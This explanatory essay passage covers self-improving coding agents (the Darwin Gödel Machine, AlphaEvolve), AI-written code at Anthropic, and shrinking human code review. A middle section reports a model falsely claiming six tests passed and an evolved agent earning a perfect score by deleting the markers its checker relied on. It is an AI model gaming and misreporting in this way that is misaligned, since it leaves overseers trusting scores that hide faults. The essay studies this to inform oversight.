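Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself, like the Gödel machine, but uses a test instead of a proof. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work on other programs and can run commands and edit files. The researchers kept the language model fixed, so the machine could change only the code around the model, such as the agent's tools and instructions.

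In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well. Any new agent that still runs and can edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

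The best agent after 80 rounds was much better than the original.

| Test | Original agent, % solved | Best agent, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, repairing real software | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, several programming languages, 50 tasks | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, with a newer language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0 | 59.5 |

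The Polyglot figures show the risk of choosing an agent by its test score. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7 per cent on the full set, while the original agent's score hardly changed. The top scorer among many agents has usually had some luck on the tasks used to select it. Most of the gain was still real, since an agent evolved on one benchmark also improved on the other. A score of 50 per cent on SWE-bench is no longer impressive, because leading models were scoring close to the maximum on that test by 2026.

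People can read what the machine changed. These changes let it view part of a file instead of the whole, replace one piece of text at a time, and make several attempts at a task, then have a language model choose the best. In one comparison, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon levelled off. This supports the researchers' view that an agent gets better at improving itself as it gets better at coding, at least for this kind of software.

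Human designers still fixed how the archive works and how the system chooses parents. In some other projects, designers give up part of that control. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two such systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure for modifying themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), uses a different measure of success, guiding its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

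### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use their system to fix a fault in the language model. When a conversation became very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool run and its results instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

The researchers had the agent's code record special markers whenever it really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool run. They hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks and ran the system for 150 rounds.

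One agent scored 1.67 by detecting and removing some of the invented tool runs. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. Its code no longer recorded the markers the check relied on, so the model could keep inventing results undetected.

As with Ofria's self-copying programs, selection favoured whatever passed the test. The researchers could see what had happened because the change was a few lines of readable code, but anyone who looked only at the scores would have chosen the wrong agent. The researchers found that such failures were more frequent when agents could see the checking code, but hiding it did not prevent them.

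### Programs that people can check

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also searches by variation and selection, but it improves a program the user supplies instead of its own code. The user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that language models propose changes to the better programs, and the evaluator takes the place of natural selection. In the version that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool for further changes.

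The result is ordinary source code, and some results can be checked completely. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method for saving multiplications, published in 1969. Anyone can confirm it by multiplying out the algebra and comparing all 16 entries with the definition. The check doesn't depend on how the language models work or why they proposed the steps, but it also doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough.

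*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) credits AlphaEvolve with provably correct algorithms and lists data-centre scheduling among its uses. People can prove that AlphaEvolve's multiplication method is correct, but they can't prove that a scheduling rule will save time next month, because that depends on which jobs arrive. They can read the rule and test it on past jobs, which gives them evidence but no guarantee.

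The results depend heavily on the evaluator, which is often hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated, because the system needed those constraints to reach valid solutions. They often learned what they had meant to ask for by looking at the system's output.

### Searching for a blueprint

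Von Neumann's constructor needs no evaluator, because its tape contains a complete description of the machine it will build. The designer can read that description before the constructor starts. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve search for a description that nobody has written, and the designer can't tell from the rules of the search which one they will find.

Both kinds of system can produce something more capable than what they started with, which von Neumann expected of automata above his threshold of complication. In his design the added capability comes from changes to the tape, while here it comes from a language model's proposals and the tests that select among them.

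Unlike biological evolution, a search lets people read each new description as code and reject it before anyone uses it. Reading is a weaker safeguard when the code trains another model, because a reviewer who understands every line still doesn't know what the trained weights will do.

### How much of AI development AI does

According to Anthropic's own figures in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

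Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code, not their value. The 80 per cent figure also counts lines, and gaps in the records could make it too low. Outsiders cannot check it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* cast doubt on an earlier, higher claim by the company's chief executive.

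Writing code is only part of building a model. Anthropic had Claude agents work on how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

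Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, and had a separate copy of Claude judge whether the researcher's choice or the model's was better. The judge preferred the best model's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' choices only about 20 per cent of the time. These results show that the model can often improve on a researcher's mistake, but not that it has better judgment overall.

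Anthropic says that, for now, people have an advantage in research judgment, which includes deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

### Whether human review keeps pace

If people are to control AI systems by reading what they write, they need enough time to read it. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck. It now has Claude check every proposed code change before it is merged, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

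A reviewer of the same kind as the author may also miss the same kinds of fault. Suppose the author leaves a fault in one change in ten, and the reviewer misses one fault in ten. If their errors are independent, one change in 100 gets through with a fault. If the reviewer misses exactly the faults the author leaves, one change in ten still does. Von Neumann's calculation for three machines that vote on each result also relied on independent errors.

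The most detailed evidence on human review comes from an ordinary software company, not an AI laboratory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer merged per month.

| | Before | April 2026 |
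|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an automated AI reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer roughly doubled, though not all of the increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.5 times what it would have been. The company's total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number of such changes rose roughly ninefold.

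Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps human review had been catching few serious faults, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss incidents and slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The measures also don't show whether anyone still understands the code, and developers need that understanding to judge what an AI system has built.

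Code review does not necessarily decline when AI writes more of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI, the same rate as in early 2024. The rate for changes with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused much of it. Among "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group of contributors, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.
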